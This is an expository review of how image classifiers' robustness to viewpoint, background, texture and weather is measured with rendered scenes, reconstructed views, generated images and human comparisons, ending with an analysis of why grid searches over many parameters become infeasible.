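A renderer can vary much more than two angles. 3DB, which Leclerc and colleagues released in 2021, lets an analyst combine many kinds of change in one experiment. Each kind of change, called a control, consists of one or more semantic parameters and the code that applies them. Some controls change aspects of the 3D scene, such as the camera, the object's orientation, the lighting or the surface texture. Others alter the finished image, for instance by adding the kinds of noise and blur common in robustness tests.

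The user supplies the 3D models and backgrounds, chooses the controls and loads a classifier. A search policy, which can be a regular grid, a random sample or an algorithm the user writes, determines which combinations to render. 3DB renders each chosen scene, runs the classifier and stores the result with the scene's parameters. On the dashboard, the user assigns two parameters to the axes of a heat map. Each remaining parameter is either fixed with a slider or averaged over.

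A realistic image with a detailed background took about 15 seconds to render. At that rate, the 400,000 views in Hamdi and Ghanem's study would take 69 days on a machine that renders one image at a time. Leclerc and colleagues spread the work over many processors and rendered about 100 images per second, a rate at which the same number of views would take a little over an hour.

All their experiments used ResNet-18, which dates from 2015 and has 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The experiments show what the software can find, but the failures they found are those of a network that was already old in 2021.

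Backgrounds had a large effect on accuracy. Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects from 16 classes in random poses against 20 backgrounds, and average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They then rendered one coffee mug in 408 settings. The classifier recognized it best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where people would expect to find mugs. Clutter may explain this, since accuracy tended to be lower against backgrounds with more edges.

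The effect of a background also depends on the object and the zoom. Mountains were good backgrounds for the mug, but the background on which ResNet-18 failed with the orange at twofold zoom was also a mountain.

The effect of orientation depended on the object's shape. Accuracy varied widely as a drill turned, but much less for a baseball or a tennis ball. This would be expected if the failures come from changes in the object's appearance, since turning a ball barely changes how it looks.

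### Accuracy painted on the object

The maps that Leclerc and colleagues painted onto their objects rely on the renderer's record of which surface point each pixel shows. For any point p, the colour is the classifier's accuracy over the images in which that point is visible:

$$A(p) = \frac{\sum_i v_i(p)\, c_i}{\sum_i v_i(p)}$$

Here $v_i(p)$ is 1 if the point is visible in image i and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is 1 if the classifier is right on that image and 0 otherwise. If the inside of a mug is visible in 40 images and the classifier gets 10 of them right, the inside gets the colour for 25% accuracy.

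Such a picture is easy to read because readers don't have to understand azimuth or elevation. The mug's bottom rim was coloured to show high accuracy, which suggested that ResNet-18 might recognise mugs better from below. Accuracy was lower when the mug's inside was visible.

The surface map loses detail. A point on a rounded object is visible from about half of all directions, so its colour is an average over a very wide range of views. A semantic trap 10° across would fill only about 0.4% of that range, too little to change the colour visibly. The map can help an analyst form a hypothesis about a part of the object, but it is unsuitable for finding small failures.

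The colour of a part also doesn't show that the part causes the errors. The inside of the mug is visible only when the camera points down into it, and the rest of the mug looks different from that angle too. Either change could cause the errors.

### Coffee in the mug

Leclerc and colleagues kept the viewpoint fixed and changed the mug's contents to separate the two explanations. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so they suspected that ResNet-18 relied partly on the coffee. They wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and ran a grid search over views that showed the inside.

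ResNet-18's prediction stayed the same for every mixture of liquids in the mug at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The model was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. As water or milk replaced the coffee, the predictions shifted towards other containers, such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

Only the liquid changed at each viewpoint, so it must have caused the changes in the prediction. This is much stronger evidence than the colours on the surface. One researcher went from the hypothesis to the result in less than a day, whereas running the same test with photographs would have meant refilling a real mug without moving it or the camera.

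A finer grid of liquids can lower the 20.7% but never raise it, because every extra mixture gives the prediction another chance to change. The figure also counts a change from "coffee mug" to "cup" the same as a change to "pill bottle". The 3D mug was difficult for ResNet-18 to classify even in simple poses. Predictions may change more readily for an object the classifier recognises poorly, so the figure might be quite different for a teapot or a banana.

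### Rendered failures recreated in a real room

A failure on rendered images matters most if the classifier would also fail on a photograph of the same scene. Leclerc and colleagues tested this in a studio for which they had a matching 3D model. They used some household objects that came with 3D models, and bought and scanned others. They then adjusted the surface textures by hand to make them more realistic.

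For each object, they chose ten rendered scenes, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They rebuilt each scene in the real room and photographed it with a handheld phone. An app laid a transparent copy of the render over the camera's view so the photographer could line up the object. They then ran ResNet-18 on the photographs and checked whether it got the same scenes right and wrong as before.

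The results agreed in 85% of cases. The renders were split equally between successes and failures, so if they carried no information about the photographs, the expected agreement would be 50%, however often ResNet-18 was right in the real room. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that many of the rendered failures are real weaknesses of the classifier. Results agreed more often for objects with simpler, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill, perhaps because metal reflections are hard to model. But each object's rate comes from ten photographs, so one photograph changes it by 10 percentage points.

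The average accuracy on a rendered map can differ from the real accuracy even when the two agree on 85% of cells. Suppose 85% of the rendered successes are also successes in the room, and 85% of the rendered failures are also failures there. A map showing success in 90% of its cells would then correspond to a real accuracy of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%. A map showing success in 20% of its cells would correspond to 29%. Rendered maps would therefore exaggerate both very good and very bad performance.

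The test also used separate scenes rather than a full map, so it offers little evidence on whether failure regions keep the same outlines in photographs. Narrow traps would be especially hard to check, because placing an object by hand can introduce an error of a few degrees. All the photographs were taken in one room with one phone, and ResNet-18 made all the predictions.

### Why rendered and photographed accuracy differ

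Leclerc and colleagues also compared ResNet-18's accuracy on simple renders with its accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs of the same classes. The results for five of the objects differ widely:

| Object | Rendered on a white background | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

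Each render shows one particular baseball or bowl alone on a white background, while the photographs show many different ones in all kinds of settings. The gap therefore mixes the effect of rendering with the effects of the object and its surroundings.

The results for the bowl suggest that surroundings can matter more than rendering. ResNet-18 recognised it in only 17.5% of the renders but in 84% of the photographs. The 3D model may not be at fault, because the bowl was among the objects for which renders and photographs agreed best in the studio. ResNet-18 tended to fail on the real bowl in the same scenes as on the rendered one. It may depend on the food or the table that usually appears with a bowl, much as it depended on the coffee in the mug.

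Surface texture is a more serious worry. Leclerc and colleagues replaced the textures of everyday objects with animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile. On images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly before the change, accuracy fell by 90–95%, and its new predictions usually matched the skin better than the object. A classifier that relies so heavily on texture may recognise a real teapot from most angles but fail on a crudely coloured 3D teapot from the same angles. Unrealistic surfaces could therefore distort a whole map rather than only a few cells.

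*Exploring the Sim2Real Gap Using Digital Twins* (2023) measures how much different defects in 3D models harm a network trained on renders. It pairs real photographs with renders that match them in camera angle, lighting, background and texture, then adds defects to the 3D models one kind at a time. Its ranking of defects might not hold for semantic maps, which use renders only to test a network trained on photographs, but the same paired design would work there too.

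In the 2022 version of their paper, Leclerc and colleagues list the need for high-quality 3D models as a limitation, because making them takes skilled artists or careful scanning. *Digital Twin Catalog* (2025) has since added detailed scans of 2,000 physical objects in 40 categories, an average of about 50 per category. With these scans, researchers could average a map over many more objects than the ten per class in Hamdi and Ghanem's study, though 40 categories are still few compared with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

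## Evidence from real photographs, generated images and human viewers

The rendered maps cover few 3D models and only old networks. Photographs would remove doubts about the renderer, and larger collections would show whether newer networks have the same weaknesses. But photographers rarely cover an object's viewing angles evenly. Researchers have therefore also used views that software reconstructs or generates, and they have tested whether people recognise the objects that networks miss.

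### Videos that circle an object

CO3D (Common Objects in 3D) is about as close as real photography comes to a semantic map. It contains 18,619 videos in 51 categories, which people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Each video can be used to plot a classifier's confidence against azimuth for a real object in real surroundings.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on CO3D frames and on ObjectPose, their own set of renders. ObjectPose has 27,540 images of 17 objects, such as a tank and a park bench, each rotated about one axis at a time. Turning the objects more than 10° from upright cut accuracy by 29.5 percentage points on average. The best network, trained on 300 million images, still lost 14.5 points. On about 10,000 CO3D frames, average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary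 photographs of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on the CO3D frames as on the ordinary photographs.

The renders and the videos seem to disagree because they show different views. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk around an object don't necessarily reach all the unusual angles. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, describe CO3D as mostly horizontal orbits from above the object. Such an orbit follows a single row of a semantic map. ObjectPose includes objects on their sides and upside down, poses that even Hamdi and Ghanem's full map doesn't cover. The small loss on CO3D is therefore consistent with the rendered failures, but it suggests that ordinary photographers encounter these failures less often than a rendered average implies.

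A small average loss can also hide large drops in confidence. Singhal and colleagues ran OV-Seg, a version of the vision-language model CLIP adapted to images without backgrounds, on the CO3D videos. In 11,157 of them, or 60%, the confidence was above 0.8 in at least one frame and below 0.3 in another. Besides viewpoint, blur or a cut-off object could also cause a low score, so they had GPT-4o-mini check one low-scoring frame from each of these videos for sharpness, framing and the outline that separates the object from the background. Only 1,504 frames passed, so about 8% of all the videos had a low score in a frame with no obvious defect. The true share could be higher, because they checked only one frame per video.

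Many of these dips may be narrow. OV-Seg was right on 5.7% of the 1,504 frames, but on 38.8% after a random rotation within the picture plane. A failure that disappears after an arbitrary rotation looks like a semantic trap, but Singhal and colleagues chose the frames for their low scores, so almost any change to a frame is likely to raise its score. They also point out that when the camera looks steeply down, rotating the picture has much the same effect as moving around the object.

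Uneven coverage is a bigger obstacle when the analyst needs particular angles. MVImgNet, another video collection, has 6.5 million frames in 238 categories. For *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) wanted frames at seven angles from 0° to 90°, spaced 15° apart. They kept a category only if at least one of its objects had a frame near every angle and the files were a manageable size. Fifteen categories qualified. Laptops were excluded because no laptop video reached 90°.

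Each angle was measured from the first frame of the video rather than from the front of the object. A 45° frame might therefore show the side of one sofa and the front of another, and averaging over sofas would make any weakness tied to a particular side harder to detect. The formula also reduces every camera movement to a single number, so 30° around the object and 30° upwards count as the same change.

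Their test compared seven image encoders on segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to the object. When the encoders had labelled examples only from the starting view, performance generally fell as the camera moved away, and it fell fastest over the first steps. Only one encoder lost more than 10% of its starting score between neighbouring angles. These smooth curves average over many objects and have a point only every 15°, so they are compatible with the jagged curves for single teapots.

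ObjectNet is a set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds, viewpoints and object rotations. It can show that accuracy falls on unusual photographs, but several things change between photographs, so an analyst can't attribute the fall to viewpoint alone. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) adds that such collections can't measure performance at the worst viewpoint, because that would require many views of the same object.

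### From the easiest view to the hardest

Singhal and colleagues also tested OV-Seg on Objaverse-LVIS, a collection of 46,207 3D models in 1,156 categories. They rendered 36 views of each object from the upper hemisphere, 30° apart, and shifted them by 10° to avoid exactly head-on views, which hide the object's depth.

They sorted each object's 36 views by the probability the model gave the correct class, then calculated accuracy over all objects at each rank, for instance on every object's hardest view. OV-Seg was right on only 12.0% of the hardest views. Because the views are ordered by probability instead of by azimuth and elevation, the resulting curve shows how severe the failures are but not at which angles they occur.

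The 12.0% is also an upper limit on OV-Seg's worst-case accuracy over the 36 views, measured here per object rather than per photograph. If OV-Seg recognises an object from every view, it also recognises it from the hardest one, so the 12.0% already includes that object.

The study aimed to repair such failures. Given one image from a bad angle, a program called TRELLIS generates a 3D model of the object and renders it from five elevations, between −60° and 60°, and 13 azimuths, from −180° to 180°. The first and last azimuths are the same, so the 65 combinations give 60 different views. CLIP and an image generator called Stable Diffusion then score how typical each view looks, and OV-Seg classifies the most typical one. This raised accuracy on the hardest views from 12.0% to 62.0% but lowered it somewhat on good views. The process takes about 13 seconds per image.

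Singhal and colleagues print a heat map showing how typical each view is, by elevation and azimuth. A semantic map would instead show whether OV-Seg recognises each view. OV-Seg tended to be right on typical views and wrong on atypical ones, which fits the idea that networks fail on views that photographers rarely take. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the typicality score comes partly from CLIP and OV-Seg is a modified CLIP, so views that suit one are likely to suit the other.

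### What the filter removes

The accuracy figures cover only 14,789 of the 46,207 objects. Singhal and colleagues excluded an object if three or fewer of its 36 renders (under 10%) were classified correctly, or if no class was predicted at least 33% more often than the runner-up. They were worried that overlapping labels, such as "orange", "mandarin orange" and "tangerine", would make sensible answers count as errors.

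The filter removes objects that the classifier doesn't recognise along with those that have bad labels. If OV-Seg misses a kettle from 34 of its 36 angles, the kettle is excluded even if its label is perfect. The rule about a clear winner also removes informative cases. If OV-Seg classifies an object as "mug" from 18 views, "bucket" from 15 and something else from three, the object is excluded, even though its large failure region would stand out on a map.

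An averaged map of the remaining objects would therefore look better than a map of the whole collection. Its best views would look especially good, because every object on it has at least four successes. The map would be useful for showing how viewpoint affects the classifier on objects it mostly recognises, but it would not show how often the classifier fails on 3D objects in general.

Every object the filter excluded must have at least one wrong view, because it either had three or fewer successes or received at least two different labels. If the filter used OV-Seg and the same 36 views, worst-case accuracy, the share of objects classified correctly from every angle, was at most 12.0% on the 14,789 remaining objects and 3.8% on the full collection. Some of the failures are only disagreements between "orange" and "tangerine".

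### Views reconstructed from photographs

TRELLIS receives an image of one side of an object and generates the rest. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is instead a network trained on many photographs of one object, taken from known camera positions. For any point in space and viewing direction, it predicts a colour and a density. To render a new view, a program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points and less to anything behind them.

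Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, used NeRFs to look for viewpoints that cause errors. They varied the camera's three angles and its movement in three directions. Most of their tests used 100 textured 3D models, with a NeRF trained on 100 images of each. ResNet-50 classified 80.7% of those training images correctly. Its accuracy was only 46% with all six parameters drawn at random within their ranges, and 62% with random camera movement but fixed angles.

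Abbas and Deny saw a similar effect when they combined rotation about three axes with changes in the object's size. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy with rotation alone by the accuracy with resizing alone predicted the combined accuracy well. A network that scored 70% and 60% on the separate tests would score about 42% on the combined one. The product predicts the average over many images but not which combinations of rotation and size fail, so it can't replace a map.

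Dong and colleagues also searched for bad viewpoints with a method that favoured broad failure regions over single points. ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the NeRF renders from the viewpoints this search found for it. They also took a "real" image from each viewpoint, which for these objects must mean a direct render of the original 3D model, and ResNet-50 misclassified 91% of those. The gap of 7 percentage points suggests that the NeRF reconstruction caused a few of the failures but not most.

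The failure regions were wide. The camera's angle around an object had a standard deviation of about 22° across the views that the search produced, and ResNet-50 still misclassified 89% of these views. Regions of this size would be easy to see on a 3° grid. The search provides little evidence about narrow traps, because it is designed to avoid them. According to *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an object's loss surface can have several separate peaks, so one broad region need not contain all the failures. Rotated photographs and rendered maps show the same pattern.

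Dong and colleagues photographed eight physical objects with a phone, including a school bus, a keyboard and an orange, and trained a NeRF on each. For each object, they searched for a bad viewpoint, filmed a short video around that viewpoint and ran ResNet-50 on 100 frames. The model misclassified at least 81% of the frames for seven of the objects, and every frame for four of those seven. It classified every frame of the orange correctly, which fits the results for rendered balls. Because the camera moved during each video, the high failure rates show that the regions of bad viewpoints extend over a range of real camera positions, which 3DB's single photographs could not establish.

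Dong and colleagues then collected the bad views of the 100 models into ImageNet-V, a test set of 10,000 images. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried had 70% to 80% accuracy on natural views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%. That score came from a large transformer, so the weakness was not limited to the convolutional networks in the maps of 2019. Every image comes from a region chosen to fool ResNet-50, so the scores are not averages over viewpoint and can't be used to rank ResNet-50 against the others. Screening shapes with ResNet complicates Hamdi and Ghanem's comparison for the same reason.

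### Sliders in image generators

Some conditions are hard to render in 3D, such as snow, which settles on surfaces, hides parts of objects and changes the light. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, can produce a convincing snowy scene from a written description. But adding "in snow" to the description only switches the snow on or off, and it may also change the rest of the picture.

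Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, turned the switch into a slider. They trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each combination of object class and condition. They then added these weights to the generator's own weights θ in an adjustable amount s:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At s = 0 the generator makes the ordinary picture. Raising s adds more snow to the same object and scene. The early steps of generation determine the picture's layout, so Dünkel and colleagues left the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps to keep the object's shape stable.

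Plotting accuracy against the slider value s gives a one-parameter semantic map. CNS-Bench has 14 sliders, six for weather and similar conditions and eight for visual styles such as cartoon and pencil sketch. None of them changes the viewpoint, so its results can't be used to test the maps over azimuth. The sliders also have no natural unit. A step from 1.0 to 1.5 may add a lot of snow to one picture and little to another, whereas 3° of azimuth is the same change in viewpoint for every object.

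For each picture, Dünkel and colleagues recorded the failure point, the smallest s at which the classifier is wrong. The number of failures rose gradually with snow but jumped at about s = 1.5 in cartoon style. The ranking of models sometimes changed with the setting. With the painting slider, a standard vision transformer did better than its rivals at low values and worse at high ones, which a single average would have hidden. Accuracy on ordinary images again predicted robustness poorly. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the transformer DeiT3 on ordinary images but lost more accuracy under these changes. The failure point records only the first error, so it misses any later range where the classifier recovers. Engstrom and colleagues had found such ranges to be common under rotation.

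### When the generator changes the object

Rotating a 3D model of a teapot can't turn it into a watering can, but an image generator might do so when only the weather is meant to change, because it makes a new picture at each setting. If the classifier then labels the watering can correctly, its answer is counted as an error.

The error can be large. If 20% of the pictures at a high setting of s no longer show the intended object, a classifier that is right on 80% of the others will have a measured accuracy of about 64%. Since the share of pictures without the intended object tends to grow with s, measured accuracy will also fall more steeply than it should.

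Removing the spoiled pictures can introduce the opposite error. On a set that Dünkel and colleagues labelled by hand, a filter that used CLIP to check how well each picture matched its class name removed 90% of the spoiled pictures but also 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it removed tended to be difficult, so the classifier looked more robust than it was. Dünkel and colleagues combined four checks, two of which compare each altered picture with the original, and removed 88% of the spoiled pictures and only 12% of the good ones. In a separate check with human judges, about 1% of the pictures in the finished benchmark did not show the right class.

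A picture can also be misleading even if it contains the right object. The jump in cartoon style may occur because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which reasonably describes a cartoon. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that their sliders also introduce other associations from the generator's training data, so a failure isn't always due to the condition the slider is named after.

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather pictures with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by condition. ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to a slider setting of s = 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most in fog. Its accuracy on the real photographs was lower than at any slider setting. The researchers attribute this to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality and size. That is plausible, but generated weather could also be easier for the classifier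 than real weather.

### Whether people recognise the same views

A failure is evidence about the classifier only if the object is recognisable in the image. Hamdi and Ghanem checked this informally, for one teapot. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 24 people. The researchers rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, upright and in unusual poses, and asked viewers to choose between two names for each.

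Half of the participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern followed, to stop them from processing the image further. Everyone then saw the same images again without a time limit and took about two seconds on average. The networks and vision-language models chose between the same pairs of names:

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
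| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Guessing gives 50% on this test, so the networks' 67.1% overstates how many images they recognised. If a viewer or network recognises a share r of the images and guesses the rest, the score is r + (1 − r)/2. On that assumption, people recognised about 98% of the unusual poses and the networks about 34%.

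Crude rendering was not the main cause of the networks' failures. When Ollikka and colleagues turned the same objects by no more than 10°, the five networks scored between 91.1% and 100%. If unrealistic surfaces had caused the failures, the networks would have failed on these images too. This supports the maps made from rendered images, whose realism was the main reason to doubt them.

The choice of images exaggerated the gap between people and the networks. Ollikka and colleagues picked the 96 poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had misclassified 45 of them. They also took the wrong name in each pair from EfficientNet's guesses. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on the others. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet misclassifies about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two results by that rate gives the networks about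 76%, still far below people, who were nearly perfect on both groups.

The averaged maps of cups left open whether networks fail together because the view is ambiguous or because of something they have in common. The five networks tended to fail on the same images, while people given only 40 milliseconds tended to fail on different ones. For instance, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. Many of the shared failures therefore don't come from ambiguous views, though some do. Abbas and Deny's best network confused a hammerhead shark with another shark when its head was out of sight, and they thought a person would do the same.

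People found a view hard to recognise when the object's long axis pointed towards them or when the view hid a distinctive detail, such as the face of a watch. They could usually identify the object with more time, so whether a view counts as recognisable depends on how long people may look. If a map marked as unfair every view that people fail to recognise in 40 milliseconds, it would mark about 30% of these unusual poses. With a limit of two seconds, it would mark almost none.

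### Vision-language models by viewpoint

In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, which included two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people with unlimited time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than the average vision network. Gemini's result shows that the large holes in the older maps are not inevitable. However, it comes from only 96 unusual poses with two possible answers per image, which is too few to rule out small traps.

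Tests from 2026 cover newer models but different tasks. *VISTA* (2026) presents a system that plans camera positions and must determine which way an object faces. It compares two models on ten household appliances and 58 of their parts, each shown from six sides. GPT-5.4 picked the correct front 92.65% of the time, against 55.88% for GPT-4o. This is a large improvement in a skill related to viewpoint, though a model can recognise a kettle without being able to identify its front.

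*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models recognise a place after the camera moves around it by at least 45°. Guessing gives 25%, and none of the 14 open-weight models, which ranged from 1 billion to 235 billion parameters, scored above 31%. Larger models did get better at recognising the place from the original viewpoint. In one comparison, accuracy across all 16 models was lowest at 135° (15%) and rose to 23% at 180°. Abbas and Deny's networks also did worst at an intermediate angle, 90°, so the size of a rotation alone is a poor guide to its difficulty. The closed model GPT-5.6 Luna did much better in some conditions, and its scores from the new viewpoints ranged from 15% to 75%.

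*PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that judge how far a task has progressed. Most did worse when the demonstration and the current image came from different cameras, and the drop was especially large for small and medium-sized models.

These tasks require a model to relate one view to another, which is harder than naming the object in a single picture. Poor results on them don't show that the same models would misname a teapot seen from behind. To find out, an analyst would have to draw the map for a current model, which takes about 4,000 queries per object at Hamdi and Ghanem's resolution.

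## Why the cost of a grid explodes with each added parameter

Photographs of teapots vary in many ways besides azimuth and elevation. An analyst might also vary the camera's distance and tilt, the teapot's horizontal and vertical position in the frame, and the direction and brightness of the light, for a total of eight parameters. A full grid over all eight would be far too large to compute at the resolution of the maps described so far.

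### Counting the images

A grid tests every combination of the chosen values. With N values per parameter, one parameter needs N images. Each of those values can go with N values of a second parameter, which makes N², and n parameters need

$$N \times N \times \dots \times N = N^n$$

Hamdi and Ghanem use N for the number of samples needed to fully characterise one parameter. Their curve for the teapot has 180 points, one every 2° of azimuth. If seven more parameters each need 180 values, a grid over all eight has 180⁸ points, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸.

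The table shows how long such grids would take, assuming 10,000 images could be rendered and classified per second. This rate is generous, since Leclerc and colleagues rendered about 100 images per second on many processors.

| Parameters | Images, 180 values each | Time | Images, 10 values each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0.02 seconds | 10 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | 32,400 | 3 seconds | 100 | 0.01 seconds |
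| 3 | 5.8 million | 10 minutes | 1,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 1.05 billion | 29 hours | 10,000 | 1 second |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 108 years | 1 million | 100 seconds |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 million years | 100 million | 2.8 hours |

The limit depends on the resolution as well as the number of parameters. Evaluating a grid over eight parameters takes 3.5 million years with 180 values per parameter and under three hours with 10. With n parameters, halving the spacing between values multiplies the number of grid points by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two parameters and 256 for eight.

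Faster computers help only a little. With N values per parameter, B images cover at most log B / log N parameters. One day at the assumed rate produces 864 million images, enough for three parameters with 180 values each or eight with 10 values each. A computer 1,000 times faster would raise these limits to five and eleven parameters.

The parameters don't all need the same number of values. A grid with 180 values for each of the two viewing angles and five for each of the other six parameters has 506 million points and takes 14 hours. Using only five values is reasonable if the confidence changes slowly with those six parameters, which the analyst would have to check. The 775-point grid over rotation and shift also had fewer values for each shift than for the angle.

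All these counts are for one object and one classifier.

### What a coarse grid misses

With ten values over a full turn, neighbouring azimuths are 36° apart. Suppose the classifier fails in a region of width w along every axis, and the analyst places a grid with a larger spacing h at random. Along one axis, the chance that a grid value falls within the region is w/h. A grid point lies inside the region only if this happens on every axis, so

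$$P(\text{hit}) = \left(\frac{w}{h}\right)^n$$

For simplicity, suppose every parameter is an angle that runs through 360°. The grid then has a 28% chance of hitting a failure region 10° wide in each parameter when there is one parameter, about 8% when there are two and about 0.004% when there are eight. An analyst who tests 100 million images on the eight-parameter grid has roughly 1 chance in 28,000 of seeing the failure.

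To be sure that a grid point falls in the region, the analyst needs a spacing no larger than the region. With eight parameters, that requires 36 values per parameter and 36⁸ (about 2.8 × 10¹²) images, which would take nine years.

A grid with fixed spacing h can miss larger round regions as n grows, because the centre of each grid cell gets farther from the cell's corners. That distance is $h\sqrt{n}/2$, and a ball with any smaller radius fits between the grid points. A 3° grid can miss a patch 4° across in two dimensions and a ball more than 8° across in eight.

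The hit probability falls with n only if the failure requires particular values of every parameter. Suppose instead that the classifier misses the teapot within a 10° range of azimuth and a 10° range of elevation, whatever the values of the other six parameters, such as lighting and distance. The chance of a hit then stays at 8%. The extra images don't raise it, because the grid of 100 million points contains only 100 different pairs of azimuth and elevation, each repeated a million times.

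### How many points a guarantee needs

Without some assumption about f, no finite grid can guarantee anything, since a failure region might be small enough to fit between any set of points. The usual assumption is a limit on the slope. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the parameter space becomes a unit cube, and require that for any two settings **u** and **v**

$$|f(\mathbf{u}) - f(\mathbf{v})| \le L \max_i |u_i - v_i|$$

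L is the maximum slope, also called the Lipschitz constant. With L = 10, a drop in confidence from 1 to 0 takes at least a tenth of a parameter's range, which is 36° for azimuth.

Suppose the analyst wants to predict the confidence at every point of the space with an error of at most e. One way is to divide the space into mⁿ small cubes and test the centre of each. Every point is then within 1/(2m) of a centre along every axis, so using the centre's confidence as the prediction gives an error of at most L/(2m). This equals e when m = L/(2e), and the number of tests is

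$$\left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^n$$

(If L/(2e) isn't a whole number, m has to be rounded up.)

No other arrangement of the tests can give the same guarantee with fewer points. Suppose every test returns a confidence of 0.5. Each result limits the confidence to between 0.5 − e and 0.5 + e only within a cube of side 2e/L around the tested point. That cube has volume (2e/L)ⁿ, so fewer than (L/2e)ⁿ cubes can't cover the space. At a point outside all the cubes, the true confidence could be above 0.5 + e or below 0.5 − e, and no single prediction is within e of both.

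This kind of proof is standard in information-based complexity, which studies how many measurements a problem requires, regardless of the method used to process them. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "fooling function" for a function whose features fall between the tests. It traces the one-parameter result to work by Sukharev in 1978 and 1979.

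With L = 10 and e = 0.1, the count is 50ⁿ, which gives 2,500 tests for two parameters and 3.9 × 10¹³ for eight, or 124 years at the assumed rate. A slope of 10 is also low for a map with semantic traps. If the confidence drops from 1 to 0 within 4° of azimuth, L is at least 90 and each parameter needs 450 values, so three parameters require 91 million tests.

Looking only for the worst point doesn't reduce the worst-case number of tests. In his lecture slides *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, Nesterov (2012) proves that finding a point within e of the minimum also takes at least (L/2e)ⁿ tests in the worst case. He imagines an opponent who gives the same answer to every test, then hides a dip in a small cube that no test has reached. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results are all the same. Nesterov concludes that the uniform grid is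 optimal in the worst case.

Choosing each test based on earlier results does help when the analyst knows more about the function. Krieg and Ullrich give the example of an increasing function of one parameter that crosses zero once. Ten tests at fixed points locate the crossing to within 1/22 of the range. Bisection, which halves the remaining interval with each test, locates it to within 1/2,048. An analyst could find the edge of a failure region this way if the confidence crossed the threshold only once, but Engstrom and colleagues found that failing angles often form several separate ranges.

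The bound covers all functions with slope up to L, and an actual classifier's map may be much easier to predict than the worst of them. The guarantee is hard to use because the analyst rarely knows L. Two tested points give a lower bound on L, but the slope may be steeper elsewhere. A correctness map has no finite L because it jumps from right to wrong. No number of tests can guarantee its values everywhere unless the analyst also knows something about the classifier's underlying confidence.

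### When smoothness or structure lowers the count

A limit on the slope still allows sharp corners. Requiring the slope to change gradually as well rules these out, but often saves fewer tests than one might expect. Krieg and Ullrich describe results for functions whose partial derivatives up to some fixed order are all at most 1 in size. Even estimating the average of such a function, with a guaranteed error, takes a number of tests that grows faster than exponentially with n. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) proves the same for recovering the whole function.

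The growth remains exponential even if the derivatives of every order are at most 1. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) cites a theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about such functions, whose values lie between −1 and 1. With fewer than $2^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ tests, no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error than predicting 0 everywhere. ($\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is n/2 rounded down.)

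For eight parameters, the theorem requires only 16 tests. The number becomes a serious obstacle at around 80 parameters, where it is about 1.1 trillion. But the figure for eight parameters depends on an unrealistic smoothness assumption. If no derivative exceeds 1, changing the azimuth alone can lower the confidence from 1 to 0 only over a full turn, so the map can't contain a narrow trap.

The exponential growth also depends on how smoothness is defined. Krieg and Ullrich mention another class of infinitely smooth functions, with a different limit on the derivatives, for which the growth is no longer exponential.

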